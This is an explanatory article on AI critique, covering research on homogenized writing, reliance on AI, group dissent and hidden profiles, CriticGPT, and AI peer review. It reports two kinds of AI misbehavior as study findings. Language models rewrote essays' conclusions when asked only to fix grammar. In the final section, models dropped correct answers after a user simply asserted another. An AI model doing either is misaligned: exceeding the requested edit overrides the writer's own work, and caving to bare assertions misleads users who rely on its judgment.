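# Does AI critique sharpen human reasoning or make people think alike?

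## AI critique and two ways to judge its effect

AI critique means asking a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, for objections to one's own claim, draft or decision. People use it to test their work and judgments before anyone else sees them. Its value is disputed because reading good objections may help a person reason better, but may also lead many people who read the same objections to reason alike.

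Suppose Marta is writing an essay for her local newspaper arguing that her city should make buses free, because this would help poor residents reach jobs. She asks an AI model for the strongest arguments against her draft. It gives three: the city would lose the fare revenue, most riders care more about how often buses come than about the price, and few drivers would leave their cars at home. Marta ignores the point about drivers, since her essay is not about traffic. She adds a paragraph on how parking charges could replace the fares and spends an hour looking for figures on bus frequency. She wrote every sentence of the finished essay herself, but the model influenced what it covers.

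### The roles a model can play

Herrmann's *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2025) describes almost this exchange, in which a user explains a solution and then asks for arguments against it and ways to improve it. Herrmann started with 650 papers and narrowed them to 16 that discussed the sparring-partner idea in any depth. Some of the papers use "coach" to mean sparring partner and others contrast the two, so it is safer to define each role by what the user asks the model to produce.

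Marta's model, acting as a critic, could have replied that the draft's argument was sound, but a devil's advocate must oppose the favoured choice whatever its merits. People given this role often argue weakly for points they do not believe, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), which is one reason designers have tried giving the role to AI.

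In a debate, Marta would be a judge, not an author. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements, one true and one false. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and then a person decided which statement was right. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. If the judge disagrees with the consultant, she will hear reasons to change her mind, but no opponent will point out flaws in the consultant's argument.

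AI can critique by asking questions, without raising any objections. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that do this. ArtBot, an art-viewing companion, might ask viewers whether learning that a work dates from a time of revolution changes their interpretation. Privy asks software developers how they would reduce a privacy risk, rather than listing remedies itself. Both tools give further help only after users type some of their own thoughts, which some participants found engaging and others found frustrating. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) mentions another design, which lets students switch between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question".

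Had Marta typed "improve this essay", the model would have acted as an editor and returned a new text.

### Criticism and rewriting

Much of the evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike comes from models that draft or edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating the effect of having a model do the revising. The researchers took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision, and gave the same drafts and comments to three language models. The students made small changes that shifted the meaning of their essays in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and often altered an essay's conclusion even when told to correct the grammar. Since the students and models worked from the same feedback, the difference came from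 who revised the essays. But because that feedback came from human experts, the study cannot show whether comments from a model would have made the students' revisions more alike.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a model. Among those with access, 28 had the model generate less than 40% of their text and used it mostly for advice or information. Their essays resembled those of the group without AI, while the essays of heavy users clustered tightly together. This is only weak evidence in favor of critique, because participants chose how to use the model, and people with firm views may be less inclined to let it write for them.

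In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) varied who supplied the ideas, who drafted and who finished the text. When one model supplied ideas to everyone and people did the writing, their scientific hypotheses varied more from person to person than they did without AI, and their short stories varied slightly less. Answers copied straight from the model were much more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that earlier research rarely varied where in the process the human contributes. None of the eleven arrangements that Nguyen and colleagues tested used the model purely as a critic.

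So we can't use a measurement of how much AI rewriting makes essays alike to estimate the effect of AI critique. But critique can also make essays more alike. If a thousand writers get the same objection and most accept it, their arguments can converge even though each writer keeps their own prose.

### Judging one person's reasoning

When a question has a checkable answer, the simplest measure is accuracy, or how often the person is right after the critique compared with before. Marta's question has no answer key, so a researcher would have to rate the quality of her argument. For example, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) scored "argument depth" by the number of inferential layers between claims and evidence. Ratings like this measure the essay, which can get better without its author understanding anything more, especially if a model wrote the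 better parts. Inoshita and colleagues also used a language model as the rater, and they cite earlier findings that such raters tend to favour machine-written text.

Accuracy also hides why people changed their minds. Overreliance means following an AI system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pair to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. To detect either one properly, researchers need to know what the person thought before the advice appeared. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them recorded a first answer. Without it, a wrong final answer that matches wrong advice looks like overreliance even if the person would have given it anyway. *Biased Minds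 Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the cases in which person and system disagree, and they carry over to objections like this:

| First answer | AI objection | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Unsound | Abandons the answer | Overreliance |
| Right | Unsound | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Sound | Corrects the answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Sound | Keeps the answer | Underreliance |

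The rates of these errors depend on which cases a study counts. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started right. Because the two percentages have different bases, comparing them doesn't tell us how much more common one error was than the other.

The table doesn't fit critique perfectly, because an objection can be sound without making the conclusion wrong. If Marta has overstated how many residents lack a car, she should correct the number, but free buses may still be a good idea. A study that measured only whether people switched sides would miss that improvement.

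Anchoring means giving a value or view more weight than its evidence warrants because one saw it first. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) traces the idea to Tversky and Kahneman (1974). Unlike overreliance, anchoring is a matter of degree, and it can happen even when the suggestion is good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, both on their own and with an AI estimate in view. In a statistical model of the AI-assisted figures, the pathologists' own estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Giving a second opinion some weight is not an error in itself, but the pull appeared whether or not the AI's figure would have improved on the pathologist's own, which suggests anchoring. A writer like Marta would be anchored to a topic rather than a number.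 She may spend her hour on whichever objection heads the list, at the expense of flaws missing from the list.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Well-calibrated people are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Researchers often score calibration with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a person gave to an answer and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. A person who knows nothing can score 0.25 by saying "50%" every time.

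In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge true and false claims about COVID-19. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard a single AI consultant. Answering 50% for every claim would have scored 0.25, better than the consultancy result. The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the gap reflects the fact that debate judges were right more often (70.1% against 60.0%).

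### Judging variety across people

None of these measures can detect whether people have started to think alike. Inoshita and colleagues point out that an essay's quality and its similarity to other people's essays are separate questions, and that neither predicts the other.

The two ways of judging the effect of AI critique can lead to different conclusions. Suppose Marta is one of five people who write to the newspaper about bus fares. All five show their drafts to the same model, receive much the same objections and revise. An editor marks each version out of 10.

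| Writer | Main argument before | Mark | Main argument after | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | For: poor residents could reach jobs | 5 | For: poor residents could reach jobs | 7 |
| Ben | For: fewer cars and cleaner air | 6 | For: poor residents could reach jobs | 7 |
| Chloe | For: fares cost too much to collect | 5 | For: poor residents could reach jobs | 6 |
| Dev | For: passengers would board faster | 4 | Against: the money should buy more frequent buses | 6 |
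| Elif | Against: the money should buy more frequent buses | 6 | Against: the money should buy more frequent buses | 8 |

Every essay is better, and the average mark has risen from 5.2 to 6.8. But the essays now make only two main arguments between them, down from five, and the newspaper's readers will no longer see the ones about air quality, the cost of collecting fares or boarding times.

The simplest way to measure this is to count distinct arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the unique rate, the share of arguments in a set that no other argument in the set substantially repeats. It compares sets of equal size, because a larger set offers more chances for repetition. Among the five writers, the unique rate drops from 100% to zero, because at least two of them make each remaining argument.

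Nguyen and colleagues instead take the average difference between two texts picked at random, where the same text can be picked twice. If any two arguments count as either the same or different, this average is the chance that the two picks differ, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each argument. For the five writers, it falls from 0.80 to 0.48. The two measures can rank outcomes differently. If four writers had ended up with Marta's argument and one with Elif's, the unique rate would be higher, at 20%, but the chance of a difference would be lower, at 0.32.

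A group's positions can change independently of its arguments. Four of the five writers began in favour of free buses and three finished in favour, so the group became more evenly divided even though it gave fewer reasons. Kim and colleagues code stance on its own scale, from strong opposition to strong support. Wording also needs its own measure, since people can make the same argument in different words.

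The critic's effect also depends on how many people use it. Nguyen and colleagues note that average quality changes in proportion to the share of people who adopt an AI system, while variety follows a curve because it depends on pairs of people. In a large town whose writers resemble these five, if half consult the model, average marks rise by half the full gain, but the chance that two essays differ falls only from 0.80 to 0.72, a quarter of the full loss. A new tool can therefore look better early on than it does once nearly everyone uses it.

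Less variety is not always bad. If fares cost very little to collect, Chloe was right to drop her argument, and a group that gives up false arguments has converged for a good reason. The worry is that people will converge on whatever the model happens to mention. Researchers can't use marks and counts to distinguish these cases unless they know whether the objections were right.

### What a fair test needs

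A fair test needs a comparison group that revises without AI, because writers can improve a draft just by rereading it and researchers would otherwise credit the model with that gain. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) offers a usable design for writing experiments. It compares no AI, one general assistant and a pair of specialised assistants, and it measures the quality of the writing, the writers' confidence and the variety of ideas across writers. A test of critique would also have to assign people to the AI critic at random and stop it from rewriting their drafts. The trial by Abdulhai and colleagues shows how many people will let the model write for them if it can.

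Researchers also need to know which objections are sound. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on technical subjects that few people know well, and had about half of their judges start from a mistaken general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and did not improve after consultancy. For an essay like Marta's, an experimenter could plant a factual error in the draft, or put one unsound objection among several sound ones, and see how the writer responds.

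A single experiment therefore has to measure both outcomes. It needs answers from each person before and after the critique, and enough people answering each question to compare their answers. Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 texts per task for each way of working, but their participants never had a critic. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges read opposing arguments but chose between two fixed statements, so their answers could not show a range of arguments.

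## How disagreement among people improves group decisions

Psychologists were studying how disagreement affects group decisions long before people could ask language models for objections. Much of their evidence comes from the hidden profile, a task in which each group member has part of the information and the best option becomes clear only when they pool it.

### How a hidden profile works

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose a long-haul pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes, such as a talent for concentrating over long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, with seven strengths and three weaknesses. The other three each had four strengths and six weaknesses. But no student saw all of this, because the researchers gave some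 facts to everyone and divided the rest among the three members:

| | A, B and D (each) | C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three members receive | 4 strengths | 1 strength, 3 weaknesses |
| Extra facts that each member alone receives | 2 weaknesses | 2 strengths |
| What one member sees | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| What the group holds in total | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

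C looks like the weakest candidate to each member. If all three arrive preferring A and start by comparing preferences, they will find that they agree and hire A. To discover that C is better, they each have to mention the two weaknesses of A and the two strengths of C that nobody else has read about, and then someone has to add everything up. When the researchers tested this division of the facts, 87% of the 71 students who saw all 40 facts chose C, compared with 11% of the 83 who saw only one member's share.

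Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that 83% of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the same information formed a hidden profile.

Groups fail partly because members negotiate over their preferences without discussing the evidence. One group in the pilot experiment mentioned no facts at all. When groups do discuss evidence, they are more likely to mention facts that everyone already knows. If each of three members has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact she has read, a fact that all three know has an 87.5% chance of coming up (1 − 0.5³), compared with 50% for a fact that only one knows. The actual groups mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones. People are also more likely to repeat facts that support the candidate they already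 prefer. Groups focus on shared information in other tasks too. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups in which members spent most of their time on information they already had in common.

Better discussion would not remove the problem entirely. People tend to stick to a faulty first preference even without a group to sway them, according to *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*. In that experiment, people who listed and organised all the information about each option were more likely to identify the best one. So part of the apparent benefit of debate could come from simply laying out the evidence.

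### When members start out disagreeing

Stasser and Titus suspected that disagreement would help groups solve hidden profiles. They gave two members information that favoured one wrong option and two others information that favoured a different one. Only 12% of these groups found the right answer, compared with 24% of groups whose information all pointed to the same wrong option. But according to a later count, the information produced the intended pattern of preferences in at most 15 of 57 groups, so the experiment was a poor test of the idea.

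Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this by asking each student for a preference first and then forming groups on the basis of the answers. They analysed 135 groups:

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| No hidden profile: everyone has all the information | 100% |
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, one prefers another | 28% |
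| Each prefers a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two prefer the same wrong candidate, one prefers C | 65% |
| Two prefer different wrong candidates, one prefers C | 59% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was initially wrong. Of the 46 groups whose members favoured different wrong candidates, 12 chose C, the correct candidate, compared with only 2 of the 28 groups that began in agreement on a wrong one. This is fairly thin evidence, since a gap that large would turn up about 4% of the time if disagreement made no difference. Having a member who favoured C had a much clearer effect. Of the 42 such groups, 26 chose correctly, although that member couldn't have proved the case from her own information. Whether a group held two positions or three made no difference to the success rate.

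The researchers could not control who would favour C, and students who picked C from misleading information may have been better judges than the rest. If so, some of the benefit of having them in the group came from their ability rather than from disagreement.

The researchers recorded the discussions on video to find out how disagreement helped, and tested two possible mediators (steps through which a cause produces its effect). One was discussion intensity. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54% in groups that agreed, and repeated each fact about twice as often.

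The other mediator was discussion bias, which the researchers measured with three scores. The first was the repetition rate for shared facts divided by the sum of the rates for shared and unshared facts. A score of 0.5 means no bias, and a group that repeated each shared fact twice and each unshared fact once would score 0.67. The second was a similar score for facts that suited the speaker's preference, and the third was for how often members introduced shared facts. On average, groups that agreed scored 0.63 and groups that disagreed scored 0.55.

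Groups talked more about C when their discussions were more intense and less biased, and groups that talked more about C were more likely to choose it. Intensity seemed to matter more than bias, because only intensity predicted how much a group talked about C when the researchers put both into one statistical model. The researchers still think both are necessary, because groups in some earlier studies talked more without making better decisions. These findings are correlational, since nobody assigned groups to talk more or to be less biased.

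In this experiment, differences among members helped groups reason well. Anything that gives all three members the same wrong preference before they meet puts them in the 7% row of the table. Members of groups that disagreed also learned more from each other, later recalling a combined 9.5 facts that they had first heard from another member, compared with 5.2 in groups that agreed.

### Assigning someone to disagree

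Many groups have no real disagreement to draw on, and few managers can replace a committee for each decision. Since the 1960s, management researchers have therefore tried to produce disagreement by procedure. Devil's advocacy usually runs like this:

1. Someone proposes a course of action, such as making a city's buses free.
2. The group assigns one person, or a small team, to argue against it.
3. The advocate presents the case against the proposal: doubtful assumptions, missing facts and ways it could fail. She does not have to suggest anything better.
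4. The group looks for any further information that the criticism calls for.
5. The decision-makers adopt, change or drop the proposal.

Dialectical inquiry takes more work, because the critics have to build a plan of their own:

1. Someone proposes a course of action.
2. The group writes down the assumptions behind it, for example that fares are what keep poor residents off the buses.
3. A second person or team replaces these with opposing assumptions, for example that infrequent service keeps people away, and designs a counter-plan to match. Here the counter-plan might be to keep the fares and run more buses.
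4. Supporters of each plan debate it in front of the decision-makers.
5. The decision-makers choose one plan, combine the two or come up with a third.

The management scholar Cosier saw the counter-plan in dialectical inquiry as its fundamental difference from devil's advocacy, and he suggested that groups might get the benefits of examining their assumptions without one. Later research partly supports him. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Richard Mason's 1969 paper on dialectical inquiry. Case studies tended to favour dialectical inquiry, and experiments tended to favour devil's advocacy. But the case studies involved practising managers working on their own organisation's strategy under a leader, while most of the experiments used students and had no leader. A case study also can't show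 what the same managers would have decided without the procedure.

Experiments usually use an "expert" approach as the comparison, in which people receive a recommendation with no challenge built in. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and the expert approach on a business case. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups using either of the other approaches.

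These results support assigned criticism over no criticism, but they do not show that disagreement itself improved the decisions. Both procedures also organise the discussion, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, and organising the information can improve decisions by itself. The comparison between the two procedures is also in doubt. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people saw the material affected the results, and questioned whether earlier experiments had set up either procedure properly.

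### Whether the dissenter has to mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a group could get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to play the dissenter. She and her students at Berkeley tested this in two experiments, which Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes in detail.

In one of them, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low award. Each then read scripted messages that seemed to come from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed too, argued for a high award out of conviction, or made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked B to be the devil's advocate.

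Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their original view. This suggests that people can treat an assigned objection as practice in defending themselves. But the comparison is with people who faced a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissenter.

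*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that authentic dissent led people to suggest more solutions, and more creative ones, than a devil's advocate did. The study also tested whether this was because listeners assume a devil's advocate doesn't believe what she is saying. It compared three kinds of advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one who openly disagreed with the case she was making, and one who openly agreed with it. In every condition, an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same script over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, and participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. The advocate who was known to believe her own case did no better than the other two.

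Like the first experiment, this one measured thinking and ideas, not whether anyone reached a correct decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note of research on dissent in general that a more creative solution is not always a better one, and that reading a dissenting message alone may differ from arguing with a dissenter in person.

Evidence from real discussions supports the same conclusion, though less starkly. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 managers and employees into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others were split two against one, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from seeking out information that favoured the option they already preferred. Confidence was an important part of the explanation.

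Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined when groups that repeatedly divided money between two options would stop putting money into a losing one. Groups were less likely to persist when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role encouraged members who already had doubts to voice them.

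### What makes dissent work

New information can't explain Nemeth's results, because the scripts gave everyone the same arguments. Persistence can't explain them either, because the dissenter in the second experiment typed the same comments for the same eight rounds whether or not the experimenter had given her a role. Persistence may still be necessary, as Nemeth believes, but testing that would require a dissenter who gives up early.

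Sincerity is a better explanation, but believing one's own objection isn't enough. The advocate who believed her own case, and whom everyone knew to believe it, failed to stimulate the others. The difference between her and the authentic dissenter was that someone had asked her to object. Nemeth's explanation is that listeners treat a person in a role differently, partly because they can't change the mind of someone who is acting. An authentic dissenter also takes a social risk, which may suggest to the others that she has a serious reason to disagree. Neither experiment tested these explanations separately, but they matter for language models, which usually object because a user has asked them to.

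Information matters more in the hidden profile, but the dissenter doesn't have to supply it. Every group had the same 40 facts spread among its members, and disagreement made people more likely to mention the ones they held. That could explain why a dissenter with the wrong answer was still useful. Nemeth makes a similar argument in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She argues that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that even a mistaken challenger frees other people to think for themselves.

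Dissent seems to prompt listeners to think of new points and to get groups to share what they know. Nemeth's experiments suggest that an assigned advocate is bad at prompting new points. They don't show whether one could get a group to share facts, because the participants had no private facts to share. A norm of critical discussion may be an easier way to get facts shared. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite work by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) in which groups with such a norm solved hidden profiles more often, without an assigned dissenter.

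### Why people need others to find their mistakes

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed an explanation for why people need an opponent to notice things they could have worked out alone. According to their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and decide when to be persuaded. People trying to persuade have little use for arguments against their own side, and they can start with a weak argument and improve it if anyone objects. Their listeners need to be more careful to avoid being misled. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, and demanding when they evaluate other people's.

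Groups do far better than individuals on some logic problems. In the Wason selection task, people must decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998) that 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups. Unlike most questions in politics or business, this puzzle has an answer that one member can prove to the rest.

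Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested the difference between producing and evaluating arguments more directly in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they judged explanations presented as other people's. One was actually their own, and the researchers had altered the record so that they appeared to have given a different answer. Among the participants who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't just defending the answer they thought they had given.

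However, the trick made the argument appear both to come from someone else and to contradict the participant's own answer. People may be strict with any argument they disagree with, whoever makes it. Research on hidden profiles supports this reading. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe earlier work in which people took information at face value when it suited their preference and examined it more critically when it did not. If that is the main effect, people will scrutinize a stranger's objections more than a stranger's praise.

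Other critics accept the evidence but not the evolutionary explanation. In his 2011 reply, *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing*, Jonathan Evans objects that people also reason alone about the future and about unfamiliar problems. The theory's practical advice doesn't depend on why reasoning evolved, because a writer who is lenient with her own draft will benefit from another reader either way. Mercier and Sperber also don't claim that every group improves reasoning. When everyone already agrees, members add arguments for the same side and nobody checks them, which fits the 7% success rate of the groups that began in agreement.

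### What disagreement costs

Disagreement takes time and can be unpleasant. In the pilot experiment, groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, while groups that agreed talked for 15. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. Those differences matter when a team must carry out its own decision.

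Outside the laboratory, disagreement has no clear average benefit. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, a meta-analysis by Yuan, Yin and Sun, combined 268 samples of teams. Teams with more disagreement about the work itself (task conflict) performed slightly worse, with an estimated correlation of −0.09. The correlation for personal friction (relationship conflict) was −0.28. The estimate for task conflict has shifted as studies have accumulated, with earlier meta-analyses putting it at −0.23 and then at −0.01.

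These figures contradict the experiments less than they seem to. A failing team may argue because it is failing, and the link between task conflict and poor performance was stronger in studies that measured both at the same time or let teams rate themselves. Most of the studies looked at outcomes other than decisions. For decision quality alone, the estimate was positive, at 0.19, but it came from only eight samples and had a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.67, which is compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit.

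De Dreu and Weingart argue that a little conflict makes people consider other perspectives but that the benefit breaks down as conflict becomes intense. Yuan and colleagues found no sign that task conflict did more damage in samples that had more of it. They did find that task conflict was worse for performance in samples where it was more closely correlated with personal friction. DeChurch (2013) combined 45 studies covering 3,218 teams and found that how members dealt with conflict explained 13% of the variation in performance, after accounting for how much task and relationship conflict they had.

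## What objections language models produce

An AI critic avoids most of the drawbacks of human disagreement because it answers within minutes and nobody has to keep working with it afterwards. The benefits depend first on whether its objections are correct, whether it maintains the correct ones when users argue back, and whether the objections vary, since a group gains little if every member arrives with the same one. Recent models do fairly well at correctness. The evidence on maintaining objections and on variety is less encouraging, although the experiments on arguing back used models that are now old.

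### How developers train and score a critic

Any chatbot will list objections on request, but a developer can also train a model for the purpose. OpenAI did this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that looks for bugs in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe the training:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and writes a description of it. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
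2. The model in training writes several critiques of the altered code.
3. Contractors rate each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentions the inserted bug, whether it overlooks other serious problems, whether it includes invented or trivial ones, and how helpful it is overall.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic until it writes critiques that the reward model scores highly.

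The inserted bugs are there to help the raters, who can more easily tell a careful critique from a careless one if they know where at least one bug is. The raters agreed with each other less often on unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

A critic's recall is the share of the real errors that it finds, and its precision is the share of its objections that are right. Suppose Marta's essay on free buses contains four mistakes, and a model makes ten objections. Three of them each identify a different mistake and the other seven are wrong, so the model's recall is 75% and its precision is 30%. A model can raise its recall by objecting more often, but the user then has to work through more false alarms. CriticGPT has a setting for this trade-off. It generates 28 candidate critiques, takes the reward model's score for each, adds a bonus for every passage the critique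 flags, and picks the critique with the highest total. A bigger bonus makes CriticGPT find more real bugs but also invent more.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of comparisons on code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But CriticGPT reported nonexistent or trivial bugs far more often than the human reviewers did. Reviewers who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than reviewers working without it.

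### Finding errors in research papers

Much of the recent evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers, because many journals and conferences publish human reviews that researchers can compare with AI reviews. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times did not turn up additional errors, so the gain came from combining different models.

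The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. For example, one paper no longer included the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Missing deletions could be a serious weakness when critiquing arguments, because the biggest flaw in an argument is often something the writer left out. But a missing consideration may be easier to notice than a missing disclosure.

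Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, so he replaced it with a harder one. The 71% figure therefore depends on how hard he chose to make the test, and nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones researchers make. He also measured recall but not precision. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while catching its 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right.

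*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83.2% of them. Most objections to an argument are not about objective mistakes, though, and a critic may be right less often when judging whether evidence is strong enough.

The most thorough test of individual objections is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026). They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

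| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of what they wrote was worth reading. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers made nearly nine on average. They consider the limit a handicap, but it may have helped the models, since a reviewer with only five criticisms to make has a reason to leave out the trivial ones.

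The ratings are also noisy. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they called most criticisms correct. Some of the models' apparent errors may be points on which experts disagree.

Most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from three weaknesses: missing knowledge of a specialised field's conventions, losing track of material spread across a long paper and its supplements, and treating minor issues as major ones. A survey at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference that provided an AI review alongside the human ones, had similar results. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors, but found them more likely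 than the human reviews to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

Opinion pieces like Marta's are harder to test, because there is no agreed list of their flaws. *ArgBench*, by Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), collects 46 tasks on arguments, including spotting fallacies and writing counterarguments. DeepSeek-R1-32b, a small open model from 2025, scored only 0.29 out of 1 on the reasoning tasks, which include fallacies, when given instructions but no examples. That result is little guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. The scoring of counterarguments is a more lasting problem, because Ajjour and colleagues measure how close a model's counterargument is in meaning to one already in the dataset. A sound new objection would therefore get a low score.

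### When the user argues back

Users often dispute a model's objections, and the model can then defend them or drop them. A good critic would drop only the unsound ones. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested something close to this with eight models from 2024 and 2025.

They began with multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers. They then showed one model the other's answer and reasoning, either as a user's reply to what it had just said or side by side with its own answer for a neutral judgment. The model's first answer was right about half the time. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

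| How the model met the other answer | Switched when its first answer was right | Switched when its first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a neutral judge | 31% | 56% |
| As a user's reply, with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a user's reply that only asserted the answer ("The answer should be C") | 76% | 93% |

Seven of the eight models switched answers more often when the same reasoning came from a user than when they acted as a judge, although for one of them, DeepSeek-V3, the difference could be chance. GPT-4o-mini switched more often as a judge. The models responded somewhat to the quality of the reasoning, since the rebuttals that changed their answers were better on average than the ones that didn't. But an assertion with no reasons swayed them more than a full argument did.

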